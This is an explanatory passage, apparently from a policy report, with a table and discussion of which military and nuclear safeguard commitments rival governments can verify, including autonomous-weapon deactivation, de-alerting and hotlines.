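### How much a rival can verify

Governments will find it easier to keep these promises if they can tell that their rivals are keeping them too. The table shows what another government could check.

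| Commitment | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling unlawful attacks | Whether an attack hit civilians | What the commander knew, and when |
| Directive 3000.09 | The published text | Test results, waivers and software settings |
| Human control of nuclear use | Public statements | The software between the sensors and the leader |
| Fail-safe reviews | That a review took place, if the government announces it | What it found, and whether anyone fixed it |
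| A policy against launch on warning | Almost nothing | War plans and the leader's intentions |
| Missiles physically off alert | Silos, if inspectors may visit | How quickly crews could reverse the change |
| Means of deactivating autonomous weapons | Hardware, such as a radio receiver | What the current software does with a stop order |
| Hotlines | Regular test messages | Whether anyone will answer in a crisis |

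Physical changes are the easiest to check. If a country promises to keep 400 missiles off alert but secretly leaves 40 ready, inspectors who visit 20 silos at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. Promises about settings are much weaker. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but neither country could inspect the other's targeting computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Software for autonomous weapons has the same problem, because one update after an inspection could change an entire fleet.

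Verification matters less when a country gains from a safeguard whatever its rival does. The United States is better off if its cancellation orders reach crews faster, even if Russia's do not, so it can make that change alone. But a country that observes a joint pause or gives up launch on warning may be worse off if its rival cheats. Governments will probably need inspections, or forces that can survive a surprise attack, before they take that risk.

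War also provides a crude form of inspection, as when Ukrainian experts took apart the Russian drones that had no antennas.
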